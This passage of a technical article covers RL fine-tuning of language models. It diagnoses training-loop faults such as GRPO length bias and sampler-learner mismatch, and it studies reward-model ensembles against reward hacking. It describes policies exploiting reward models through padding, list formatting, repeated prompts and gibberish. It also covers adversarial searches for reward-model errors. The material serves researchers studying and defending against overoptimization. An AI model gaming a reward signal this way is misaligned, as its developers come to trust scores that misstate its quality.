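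Developers need measurements from their own runs to set a KL limit. People can compare answers from checkpoints at, say, 5, 10, 20 and 40 nats with answers from the reference policy. The KL distance at which their preference for the checkpoint's answers stops growing is a usable limit for that set-up. Developers would need to measure it again if they changed the reward model or the algorithm, or if answers became much longer.

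## Faults in the training loop that look like reward exploitation

Answers can grow longer, KL can spike and a policy can collapse even when the reward model makes no mistakes. The clearest evidence comes from training on mathematics, where a program gives each answer 1 if its final result is correct and 0 otherwise. Padding a wrong answer can't raise that reward, so if wrong answers keep getting longer, the developer should check the loss and the software.

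### How the GRPO loss lengthens bad answers

GRPO gives each response in a group an advantage $A_i$, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. Without PPO's clipping, the objective is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\rho_{i,t}$$

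where $G$ is the number of responses in the group, $|y_i|$ is a response's length in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response.

The factor $1/|y_i|$ spreads each response's advantage evenly over its tokens. An advantage of −1 becomes −0.01 per token in a 100-token answer and −0.001 per token in a 1,000-token answer, so a longer bad answer gets a smaller penalty per token. Among good answers, shorter ones get a larger boost per token.

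For the first update on a fresh batch, the gradient is the same as if each response had received a reward of $A_i/|y_i|$. The loss therefore favours long bad answers over short bad ones even when the reward model's scores don't depend on length, and testing the reward model on content-matched pairs would not reveal the problem.

Average length may not reveal this length bias. If good and bad answers to a prompt have the same spread of lengths, their advantages cancel at every length. But the bias still affects what the policy does partway through an answer. After a wrong step, the expected advantage is negative, so the loss favours a long continuation, while after a promising start it favours a short one.

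*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified the bias and proposed a corrected loss, Dr. GRPO. It replaces the answer's length, $|y_i|$, with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, and no longer divides by the group's standard deviation. With a constant of 1,000 and an advantage of −1, every token gets −0.001 regardless of the answer's length.

A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained on mathematics with GRPO and, in a separate run, with Dr. GRPO. Reward and length rose together in both runs, but under GRPO the answers kept lengthening after the reward gains had slowed. Under Dr. GRPO they did not, and wrong answers on five benchmarks were much shorter than under GRPO. This is good evidence that the loss contributed to the lengthening. But the two losses differ in both the length divisor and the normalization by standard deviation,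 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the divisor.

PPO users may have the same problem. PPO's published objective doesn't divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found the division in all five open-source implementations they checked.

Later results support the direction of the effect more clearly than its size. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that GRPO's averaging left incorrect answers longer than correct ones on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a simpler training method produced longer outputs using both correct and incorrect answers than using only correct ones.

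*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same mechanism but calls its effect on GRPO "not very significant" because positive and negative contributions roughly balance in a single step. It reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses.

The choice of loss seems to matter less for accuracy. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 80 steps on school mathematics. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for the standard loss. This difference was no larger than the spread between runs. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) also found the same performance trends with either loss. A developer who watches only benchmark scores could easily miss the bias.

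The correction also makes the gradient noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026). Another common fix divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token the same weight. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) argues that the balance between good and bad answers then depends on their lengths. If there are equally many of each, with equal and opposite advantages, and the bad ones average 600 tokens and the good ones 200, the bad ones carry three times the weight. The same is true of Dr. GRPO, which also sums over tokens without averaging within each response.

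Plotting the average lengths of positive-advantage and negative-advantage responses to the same prompt over training can reveal the fault. If the reward model favors length, the longer responses to a prompt should tend to have positive advantages. If the loss is responsible, responses with negative advantages should become longer relative to the others. Wrong answers are often longer even before training, so the change in the gap is more informative than the gap itself. A short second run with a constant divisor and the same reward model can confirm the diagnosis.

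### When the sampler and the learner disagree

Most training systems run the policy in two programs. A fast inference engine generates the responses, and a training engine recomputes their token probabilities to obtain gradients. The *sampler* is the distribution the inference engine draws tokens from, and the *learner* is the distribution the training engine computes and updates. Both are distinct from the reference policy, which stays frozen.

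The policy-reference KL measures how far the learner has diverged from the reference, and it normally grows as the policy learns. The divergence between the sampler and the learner should stay close to zero if both use the same weights.

The difference between the token probabilities computed by the sampling engine and the training engine is never exactly zero in ordinary systems. The engines perform the same sums in different orders, and rounding makes the results differ slightly. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many subnetworks, a rounding difference can change which subnetworks process the token.

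Settings can cause larger discrepancies. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) mentions samplers that draw only from the most likely tokens but report probabilities for a different distribution, and code that converts a response to text and then back into different tokens. These faults are worth checking first because they are easy to fix.

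Small numerical differences between the inference engine and the learner can ruin a run. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared an ordinary inference engine with one built to reproduce the learner's probabilities exactly. With the ordinary engine, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model improved until about step 280. Its reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255 in training and from 0.293 to 0.067 on held-out competition problems. With the exact engine, these rewards reached 0.753 and 0.534. Only the engine differed between the two runs, which is unusually direct evidence that the mismatch caused the collapse.

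In a GRPO experiment from the same work, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while the estimated KL between successive policies stayed nearly flat. A flat curve for this KL therefore doesn't rule out a mismatch.

The average difference between the engines' token probabilities can also look harmless. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report by Meituan on a model for text, images and sound, describes collapses that began with one or a few tokens. The sampler assigned such a token a probability above 0.4 and the learner assigned it about 0.01, while their probabilities for the other tokens in the response differed by about 0.001.

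The report describes how the damage spreads:

1. The sampler draws a token that the learner considers very unlikely.
2. The rest of the response continues from that token and becomes unreliable, often ending in garbled text.
3. Training on these responses makes the policy more likely to produce such tokens again.
4. Entropy (how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens) rises, gradient norms surge, and the sampler and learner move further apart.
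5. Reward falls.

The report shows that entropy, gradient norms and divergence rose together, but this alone doesn't prove which rose first. The best support for the account is that training became stable once the developers removed the affected responses.

One such token can also produce a KL spike. Suppose the learner is still identical to the reference, but the code computes policy-reference KL with the sampler's probability of 0.4 instead of the learner's 0.01. The token then adds log 40, or 3.7 nats, to the KL of its response. Recomputing the KL with the learner's probabilities would remove this false spike, so any spike that remains reflects a real change in the learner.

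### Correcting for the mismatch

The usual correction multiplies each token's gradient by an importance weight,

$$k_t=\frac{\pi_{\text{learner}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{sampler}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

with both probabilities computed at the weights that produced the response. If the sampler draws a token twice as often as the learner would, each occurrence counts half. PPO's clipping does not do this job, because it normally limits the change from the old learner to the new one.

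Exact weights can be very large when the sampler gives a token far less probability than the learner does. Truncated importance sampling therefore uses $\min(k_t, C)$ for some cap $C$, which reduces the variance but introduces some bias. Masking discards tokens or whole responses whose weights fall outside set limits.

The effect of a fixed cap on importance weights depends on the token's probability. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the disagreement between engines as the ratio of the learner's odds for a token to the sampler's. If that ratio is three, the importance weight is 2.8 for a token with a learner probability of 0.1, but only 1.02 for one with 0.99. A cap of 2 would change the first weight and leave the second alone, although the engines disagree equally about both tokens. Yu and colleagues tightened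 the cap as the learner's probability rose, which gave the best average benchmark score of the corrections they tried on three mixture-of-experts models.

Truncated weights work well in only some runs. In the experiments with an exact engine, truncating the weights and rejecting responses with a large total mismatch brought a 1.7-billion-parameter model close to the exact engine's results. In *LongCat-Next*, truncated weights delayed the rise in entropy by only a few steps.

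The anomalous token has a weight of about 0.01/0.4, or 0.025, so the correction already removes most of its gradient, and the cap never applies. But the sampler and learner may agree on every later token, given the garbled text before it. Those tokens would then keep weights near 1, and the policy would train on them in full. Yu and colleagues point out that a token's weight corrects for the choice of that token but not for how the response reached that point.

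Averaging over the response can hide the problem. If the other 999 tokens in a 1,000-token response have weights of 1, the geometric mean of all the weights is 0.996. *P1-VL* (2026) discards responses based on this kind of mean, so it would keep such a response. *LongCat-Next* instead discards a response if the sampler and learner probabilities differ by more than a threshold for any token, or if the response's entropy is unusually high for its batch.

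The log should therefore include the largest probability difference in each batch and the number of responses containing a difference above, say, 0.4. If either rises before the reward falls, there is strong reason to suspect a mismatch.

### Stale, quantised and sparse samplers

Developers sometimes accept a larger mismatch to speed up sampling. They may let the sampler keep old weights for several updates (a stale sampler), store its numbers at low precision (a quantised one), or have it read only part of the preceding text (a sparse one).

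Li, Zhou and Lan compared the first two on a small arithmetic task with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Training without either mismatch raised accuracy from 8.2% to 46.5%. The table gives accuracy after 40 steps. Score centering, a different correction, subtracts the average gradient that the sampler's own distribution would produce at each position.

| Correction | Quantised sampler | Stale sampler |
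|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated importance weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

The test had only 64 problems, so differences of a few points mean little, but no correction came near full accuracy with the stale sampler. Rounding errors stay about the same size during training, whereas the lag grows with every update, and each biased update adds to the next lag. A developer can separate the two by having the training engine score the responses with the sampler's old weights. Any difference between these scores and the sampler's own probabilities is numerical, and any difference between them and the current learner's probabilities is lag.

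Importance weights for lag stop working when a few of them dominate. The effective sample size, as a share of the $n$ weights in a batch, is

$$\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{n\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size, divided by the number of samples, equals 1 when all the importance weights are the same. One weight of 12 among ninety-nine weights of 1 lowers it to about 0.5. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, importance weighting failed at step 11, just as this share fell below one half. Copying the current model weights to the sampler at that point prevented collapses in the same experiments.

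Quantised samplers tend to produce repetitive or garbled tokens in long responses. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *QaRL*, found these tokens mostly in responses with negative advantages. A developer could mistake this pattern for the length effect of the GRPO loss, but reading a few of the responses should distinguish the two. Quantised sampling lowered a 30-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 52.1 to 45.7. When the learner used the same low precision in its forward pass, the score recovered to 51.2.

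The remedies listed in *FP8-RL* (2026) also reduce the disagreement at its source. They include matching the engines' numerical routines, replaying the sampler's choice of subnetworks in the learner, and using the FP16 number format in both engines, since it rounds more finely than the usual BF16. Gu and colleagues had numerical failures when they stored the learner's weights in FP16, so the switch to FP16 needs its own test.

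With sparse samplers, answers became shorter as training collapsed. *Sparrow* (Zhou, Sadhukhan and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap between the sampler's and learner's next-token distributions, where 1 means identical. The average overlap was too similar in stable and collapsing configurations (0.977 and 0.968) to serve as a warning. The fifth percentile, which describes the worst-matched tokens, was far more informative, and keeping it above roughly 0.86 to 0.90 generally kept training stable. Under very aggressive sparsity, neither truncating weights nor rejecting badly matched responses stabilized training.

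### Truncation at the length cap

Training code cuts off any response that reaches a maximum length. As responses grow, more of them reach this cap and the average length levels off, which can look as though the policy has stopped lengthening its responses. If half the responses are cut off at 1,000 tokens and the rest average 600, the recorded average is 800, however long the truncated responses would have become.

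Truncation appears in the logs as responses that end without an end-of-answer token and as a spike at the cap in the length histogram. If a program computes the reward by looking for a final result, an unfinished answer gets zero, so reward falls as truncation increases. A learned reward model scores the fragment, and that score could be wrong in either direction if the model's training comparisons contained only complete answers.

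You can test whether the length cap is causing a fall in reward by letting the policy finish a sample of truncated responses under a higher cap and scoring them again. If their rewards recover, the cap was responsible.

Some systems drop truncated responses from the batch or carry them over to a later one. The length chart then covers only finished responses, and dropping the truncated ones also removes any penalty for running too long. If truncated responses stay in the batch with a negative advantage, GRPO divides their penalty by length, which makes it very weak. At a cap of 4,000 tokens, an advantage of −1 becomes −0.00025 per token.

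### Entropy collapse

Entropy rose when responses became garbled in *LongCat-Next*, but it can also fall until the policy writes almost the same answer every time. All the responses in a GRPO group may then get the same reward, which makes every advantage zero and stops learning. *What Broke & Why* describes this as groups "going unanimous" while gradients vanish.

When the policy's answers lose diversity, the logged token entropy falls, each prompt gets fewer distinct answers, and more groups have rewards with no spread. The reward curve is flat, as it would also be if the policy had learned all it could. Sampling a few dozen answers to one prompt and counting the distinct ones helps to distinguish the two cases, at least on open questions that have many good answers.

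Exact ties are rare with a learned reward model, but dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in score. Two nearly identical answers with scores of 0.700 and 0.701 get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if one were excellent and the other useless. As the answers become less varied, GRPO increasingly trains on trivial score differences. Logging each group's standard deviation before the division would reveal this.

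PPO's clipping can contribute to the loss of variety. With the common limit of 20%, raising a token's probability from 1% improves the objective only up to 1.2%, whereas raising one from 50% improves it up to 60%. Gu and colleagues discuss DAPO, a variant that uses a higher upper limit to encourage exploration.

Low entropy can come from a loop fault or from a policy narrowing onto an answer that the reward model scores too highly. In the second case, proxy reward should rise as entropy falls, and people can judge whether the remaining answer deserves its score.

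### What happens to the proxy reward

Exploitation raises the proxy reward by definition. Sampler-learner mismatch, truncation and entropy collapse usually lower it or leave it flat, because none of them selects for high-scoring responses. If proxy reward is falling while answers lengthen or KL spikes, the developer should check the training loop before collecting new preference data.

A model can still learn for a while in a faulty run, as the mixture-of-experts model did for 280 steps before its reward fell. The length bias in GRPO also accompanied rising reward in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so longer answers and rising reward don't by themselves indicate a fault in the reward model.

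Combining several rewards can cause a problem that is part training-loop fault and part reward exploitation. *EFRame* (2025) considers a reward for correctness with a smaller one for brevity. When every answer in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only by brevity, and GRPO's normalisation enlarges that difference. The policy then learns to write short wrong answers, and its total reward rises. Each reward may be sensible on its own, but the loss makes brevity the main objective for that group.

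Exploitation can also leave the reward chart flat. Some charts show reward minus the KL penalty, which may cancel the increase. Others show rewards normalised within each batch, which always average zero. A bounded reward may also already be near its maximum.

The pattern is also less certain for learned reward models, because most of these experiments checked answers against known results. Garbled text rarely contains a correct final result, but a reward model may never have seen such text and could score it highly. A mismatch could then lead the policy to responses that the reward model overrates, and the policy could learn to produce more of them. In that case, fixing only the software or only the reward model would leave part of the problem.

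Scoring saved responses from several checkpoints with one frozen reward model, outside the training code, gives a more reliable reward curve. Generating a second set of responses with the training engine, or an engine that matches it exactly, shows whether the curve depends on the generation software.

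## Disagreement in an ensemble of reward models

If the proxy reward is still rising after the developer has checked the training code, the next step is to check whether the reward model scores the new answers correctly. Comparing its scores with those of other reward models is an easy first check. An ensemble is a set of reward models, called members, that learn the same task from different random starting points or different subsets of the comparisons. Members tend to disagree on answers whose scores the data don't determine, so growing disagreement about the policy's answers suggests that the policy has begun producing kinds of answers that the comparisons don't cover.

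### Removing the arbitrary constant

The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change when a reward model adds the same constant to its scores for every answer to a prompt. Ensemble members can therefore give an answer different raw scores even when they agree on how much better it is than the other answers, so the spread of raw scores may not reflect real disagreement.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
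|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| Answer B | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| Answer C | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The scores for A have a standard deviation of 2.4, yet every member puts A exactly 1 point above B.

The constants also interfere with rules for combining scores. Every answer gets its lowest score from member 3, so taking the minimum is the same as using member 3 alone. The minimum is higher for C (0) than for A (−1), although members 1 and 2 both score A above C. Subtracting each member's score for B from its other scores removes the constants. A then scores 1, 1 and 1, and C scores 0, 0 and 2, so A has the higher minimum.

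Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with the problem during training by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each comparison, which pulls every member's scores towards a common zero. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) subtracts a baseline for each prompt before taking the minimum. Standardising each member's scores over the whole dataset is not enough, because members can still have different offsets on individual prompts, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) point out in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*.

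Three measures avoid the problem.

*Spread of score differences.* For each prompt, take an answer $y$ from the current policy and a fixed answer $y_0$ from the reference policy. Each member $m$ gives a difference, and the spread is the standard deviation of these differences over the $M$ members:

$$\Delta_m = r_m(x,y)-r_m(x,y_0),\qquad s(x)=\sqrt{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\Delta_m-\bar\Delta\big)^2}$$

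The constant cancels in $\Delta_m$. If the reference answers are the same at every checkpoint, any growth in $s$ comes from the policy's answers. If some members give larger differences than others on all kinds of answers, the differences should first be put on a common scale using pairs of reference answers.

Rank correlation measures how similarly two members order several sampled answers to the same prompt. It isn't affected by constant offsets or differences in scale between the members' scores. But it falls when the policy's answers become more similar in quality, even if neither member becomes less accurate. Suppose true reward has a variance of 1 across answers and each member adds independent error with a variance of 0.5. The two members' scores then correlate at 1/1.5, or 0.67. If the variance of true reward falls to 0.25 while the error variance stays the same, the correlation drops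 to 0.25/0.75, or 0.33.

The *held-out gap* is the difference between how much the policy's answers have gained under the driving reward model, whose score training maximises, and under a reward model kept out of training. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats this gap as the degree of overoptimization. That is reasonable in gold-model experiments, where the held-out model defines the true reward, but with an ordinary held-out model, noise selection alone produces a gap from the start.

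The size of this gap is predictable. If the two models' scores for the reference policy's answers are jointly normal with equal variance, then

$$\frac{\text{gain under the held-out model}}{\text{gain under the driving model}}=\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their scores within a prompt. Stronger selection on the driving model's score raises both gains but leaves the ratio unchanged. A falling ratio therefore suggests that the driving model's errors are larger on the new answers than they were on the old ones.

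### Reward models that differ only in their random seeds

In the most thorough early study of this kind, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

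The 25 models performed similarly on held-out comparisons. The 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on helpful dialogue, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

The models were much less interchangeable when choosing the best answer. Given 16 summaries, two of the largest models picked the same one as best 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 40% if they did not. Two reward models with similar accuracy on a test set may therefore train different policies.

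The next table shows how much the average reward rose when one of these models picked the best of $n$ summaries. The last two columns give the gain for the same summaries under other models and that gain as a share of the gain under the picking model.

| $n$ | Gain under the picking model | Under models with the same pretraining seed | Under models with a different pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|
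| 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 (90%) | 0.49 (76%) |
| 8 | 1.48 | 1.33 (89%) | 1.13 (76%) |
| 64 | 2.21 | 1.96 (89%) | 1.68 (76%) |

A held-out model that shares the driving model's pretraining is a poor check because it shows less than half of the gap that a model with different pretraining shows. Bai's group made this kind of comparison in 2022 with reward models that were trained on separate halves of the data but had similar pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that the gap Bai's group found probably understated the exploitation.

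The shares hardly change between 2 and 64 candidates. With the smallest models, the share under different pretraining fell from 83% to 80%. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the gap to the shift towards unfamiliar answers, but noise selection would also produce a constant share. These best-of-n results therefore provide little evidence that a wider search reached answers on which the models were unusually unreliable.

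Reinforcement learning can move a policy far from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 training steps and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The average correlation between the two rankings fell during training, and it fell most when the KL penalty was weak. It was also lower for pairs with different pretraining seeds than for pairs that shared one. Some of the fall could be due to the summaries becoming more alike, but scores from a larger evaluator model show that quality also fell in some runs.

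The table gives that evaluator's scores after training on helpful dialogue with the smallest reward models. The ensembles average the scores of five members.

| KL coefficient | Single reward model | Ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds | Ensemble with different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

When the penalty was strong, it hardly mattered whether the ensemble members had different pretraining seeds or different fine-tuning seeds. When the penalty was weak, different pretraining seeds prevented most of the damage, while different fine-tuning seeds prevented little of it. Even with different pretraining seeds, quality fell when the penalty was lowered from 0.05 to 0.025. The evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble members, so it may share some of their errors. A separate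 language model that was not trained on those comparisons found more cases in which further training lowered quality.

### Penalising disagreement during training

A developer can also use disagreement to change the reward. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the plain average with two more cautious rules. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score in the ensemble, $\min_m r_m(x,y)$. Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average:

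$$R_{\text{UWO}}(x,y)=\bar r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(r_m(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2$$

Suppose four members score a bad answer 0 and a fifth mistakenly scores it 5, all on the same scale. The average is 1, the minimum is 0 and the variance is 4, so with $\lambda=0.5$ the uncertainty-weighted reward is $1 - 0.5 \times 4 = -1$. The minimum and the uncertainty-weighted reward would both rank this answer below one that every member scores at 0.5, but the plain average would rank it above. If all five members mistakenly scored the bad answer at 1, every rule would give it a reward of 1.

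*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) generalizes such penalties by replacing the single score with a distribution over possible rewards. For a normal distribution, a standard robust formula also gives the average minus a multiple of the variance. The accuracy of the distribution limits the protection, and the distribution is too narrow when ensemble members share an error.

Coste and colleagues tested the rules in a gold-model set-up with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Their five ensemble members had the same pretraining and training data, and differed only in the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In some runs, they randomly flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human labellers.

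With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 candidates, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The plain average led to overoptimization when labels were noisy, but neither cautious rule did. With PPO, the cautious rules alone reduced overoptimization but didn't remove it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 removed it with little loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

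They also found that, with noisy labels, the variance among members rose about 2.5 times when PPO maximised their average reward, but only about 20% when it maximised the uncertainty-weighted reward. The penalty worked as intended, but it also made disagreement much less useful as a warning. Once the policy is trained to keep a particular set of members in agreement, their agreement is weak evidence of quality. A developer who uses an uncertainty penalty should therefore measure disagreement using members that play no part in the reward.

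### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

The main reason is probably that Coste and colleagues took their labels from a gold model and added only random errors. Such errors aren't correlated with any particular trait, so they don't lead every member to reward the same one. They do make members less stable, which explains why disagreement started much higher with noisy labels and why ensembles helped more there. Human labels can contain consistent preferences for length or style, which ensembling cannot average out.

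A gold score also cannot reveal an error that the gold model shares with its proxies. Coste and colleagues' gold model had learned from human preferences. If it scored padding too highly, padded answers counted as better. Eisenstein and colleagues read the trained policies' answers for changes in style, so they could find faults that no reward model in the experiment penalised.

The amount of training may also have contributed. Eisenstein and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps at each KL coefficient, roughly to convergence, while most of Coste and colleagues' PPO runs lasted 3,000 steps. The studies used different models and batch sizes, so the step counts aren't strictly comparable, but a policy is generally less likely to find reward-model errors in a shorter run.

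The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, ensembles improved on a single reward model, but some ensemble runs with a weak KL penalty or none still overoptimized. Coste and colleagues emphasise that a small penalty was enough to stop this, while Eisenstein and colleagues emphasise the undesirable behaviours that remained even when the scores looked good.

### When every member makes the same mistake

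In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds did not prevent reward exploitation. In the dialogue runs, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%. In the Reddit runs, summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong.

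When policies were trained separately against each of the five members, list use reached about 50% for only three of them. It also reached 50% in the policy trained on their average. So training on the average can produce a bad habit that most members reward highly, even when some reward it less.

Counting lists in the preference data would not have predicted this, because lists appeared in roughly 8% of both preferred and rejected answers. When only one of two answers contained a list, it therefore won about half the time. The members may have been rewarding something that tends to accompany lists, or generalizing from a pattern elsewhere in the data.

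Members trained with different seeds can extrapolate alike because they still share the same comparisons, architecture and source of pretraining text. Suppose the answers in the data run up to 200 tokens, and longer ones tend to win. Five members might learn to add 0.0090, 0.0095, 0.0100, 0.0105 and 0.0110 points per token. If the policy then writes 300 tokens more than the longest answer in the data, the members add between 2.7 and 3.3 points for the extra length, with a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of only 0.21. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean still leaves a gain of 2.8, and even the lowest member's gain is 2.7.

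Eisenstein and colleagues argue that ensemble members differ most near the decision boundary, where it is unclear which answer is better, and can agree confidently on examples far from the training data. Optimisation pushes the policy away from that boundary. They suggest methods that measure distance from the training data directly.

Afrin and Shihab's analysis shows how little disagreement reveals about the error that remains after averaging. Let each member's error be $c+u_m$, where $c$ is the same for all members and the $u_m$ are independent, with equal variance. If offsets have been removed, then

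$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the average})=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{M},\qquad \mathbb{E}(\text{disagreement})=\frac{M-1}{M}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores for a single answer. The shared error $c$ does not appear in the second expression at all. The table compares two ensembles of five members. Every member has an error variance of 1, so all ten are equally inaccurate.

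| | Shared variance | Member-specific variance | Expected disagreement | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly specific errors | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Mostly shared errors | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The ensemble with a tenth of the other's disagreement has more than four times the error variance, so a developer who picked the ensemble with less disagreement would pick the worse one.

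No statistic computed from the scores can isolate an error that every member shares. If every member gives a padded answer 2 extra points, either the padding is worth 2 points or every member is wrong by 2, and the scores are identical in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as human judgements or answers that a program can check.

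### Tests on newer reward models

The 2023 experiments used small models that are now old, but more recent work shows much the same strengths and weaknesses.

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, trained five preference models on separate sets of prompts, using labels from a language model. Each model takes a pair of answers and outputs the probability that one is better, so the outputs can be compared across models without removing an arbitrary constant. The ensemble's average prediction matched the label 92.0% of the time in the tenth of held-out comparisons where the models disagreed least, and 59.4% of the time in the tenth where they disagreed most.

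Disagreement is therefore useful for choosing which answers people should check, but much less useful for confirming that the rest were scored correctly. The ensemble was wrong on 24.3% of all comparisons, so the 10% of comparisons with the most disagreement contained only about a sixth of its errors.

Formenti and colleagues then trained two policies against each other, one to write answers that provoke disagreement and the other to write answers that resist it. Average disagreement rose from 0.0051 to 0.0139, and comparisons that combined high disagreement with a wrong prediction became about twice as common (9.6% against 4.4%). But the ensemble was wrong on only 19.4% of all the trained policies' comparisons, against 34.3% for the untrained ones, possibly because the untrained policies produced more near-ties, which are easy to get wrong. Average disagreement therefore can't be read as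 an error rate when comparing two policies. The models were small, and the labelling model may have its own biases.

Small variations in disagreement appear to be a poor guide to an answer's quality, but very large disagreement deserves attention. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The correlation between the two models' disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 on ordinary answers and −0.70 on answers from a policy trained to make them disagree. The second figure probably overstates the relationship, because that policy's training also pushed it towards answers that one of the models scored low. The first may understate it, because the researchers standardised scores only across the whole dataset, which left offsets between prompts.

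They used the same method to attack three leading reward models of the time. The attacking policy had to write answers that the target scored above average and a second reward model scored very low. Human judges confirmed that the target gave the worse answer a higher score in 100% of the attacks on a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, 83% on a Nemotron model with 70 billion, and 79% on one with 340 billion. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the larger one to text without punctuation. Attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other. These are clear examples of member-specific error, even in large reward models.

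Adding about 1,000 such answers to the training data as rejected examples made reward models more robust. Policies could train against them for up to three times as many steps before exploitation began. In the runs judged by other language models, training was also more stable than with ensembles that averaged scores or penalised their spread. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the search will miss an answer that every reward model overrates. They also noticed that answers often remained good when ordinary training ran well past its best point, apart from quirks such as too much formatting. Those quirks look more like the shared habits Eisenstein and colleagues found than like gibberish.

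Repairing known errors doesn't guarantee that the next run will be safe either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports retraining a reward model on comparisons that targeted the behaviours a policy had exploited. The reward model's accuracy stayed about the same. In the next run, scores on the MindEval benchmark again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and most of the policy's bad behaviours were new. A developer who checked only for the old behaviours would have missed this bias substitution and thought the repair had worked.

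Greater variety among ensemble members may not prevent training from collapsing. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgements of models from four families. The reward curve became smoother, but training still collapsed late in the run, as it had with one evaluator. The evaluators were language models answering yes-or-no questions, and one was the policy itself, so the result may not apply to trained reward models.

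In a small audit, Afrin and Shihab found that four judges from several model families reduced error only about as much as 1.5 independent judges would. The true number could be higher because they measured errors against another learned judge, and by their analysis any noise in that judge looks like an error that all the others share. In a separate test on school mathematics, five judges chose correct answers slightly more often than single judges did, and no rule for combining scores clearly beat the plain average. The model writing the answers was right only 3% of the time, so any differences would have been hard to detect.

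Cost is the usual objection to ensembles, particularly to those that need separate pretraining. The related-work survey in *UMM-RM* (2025) lists three cheaper designs:

- *Several scoring layers on one shared network.* This adds very little computation, but the members have nearly everything in common.
- *LoRA ensembles.* Each member adds a small set of trainable weights to the same frozen network. According to the survey, an earlier comparison found these more effective against reward exploitation than separate scoring layers.
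- *Weight averaging.* The developer trains several reward models and averages their parameters into one. This can make scores more reliable on unfamiliar answers, but it leaves no spread to monitor.

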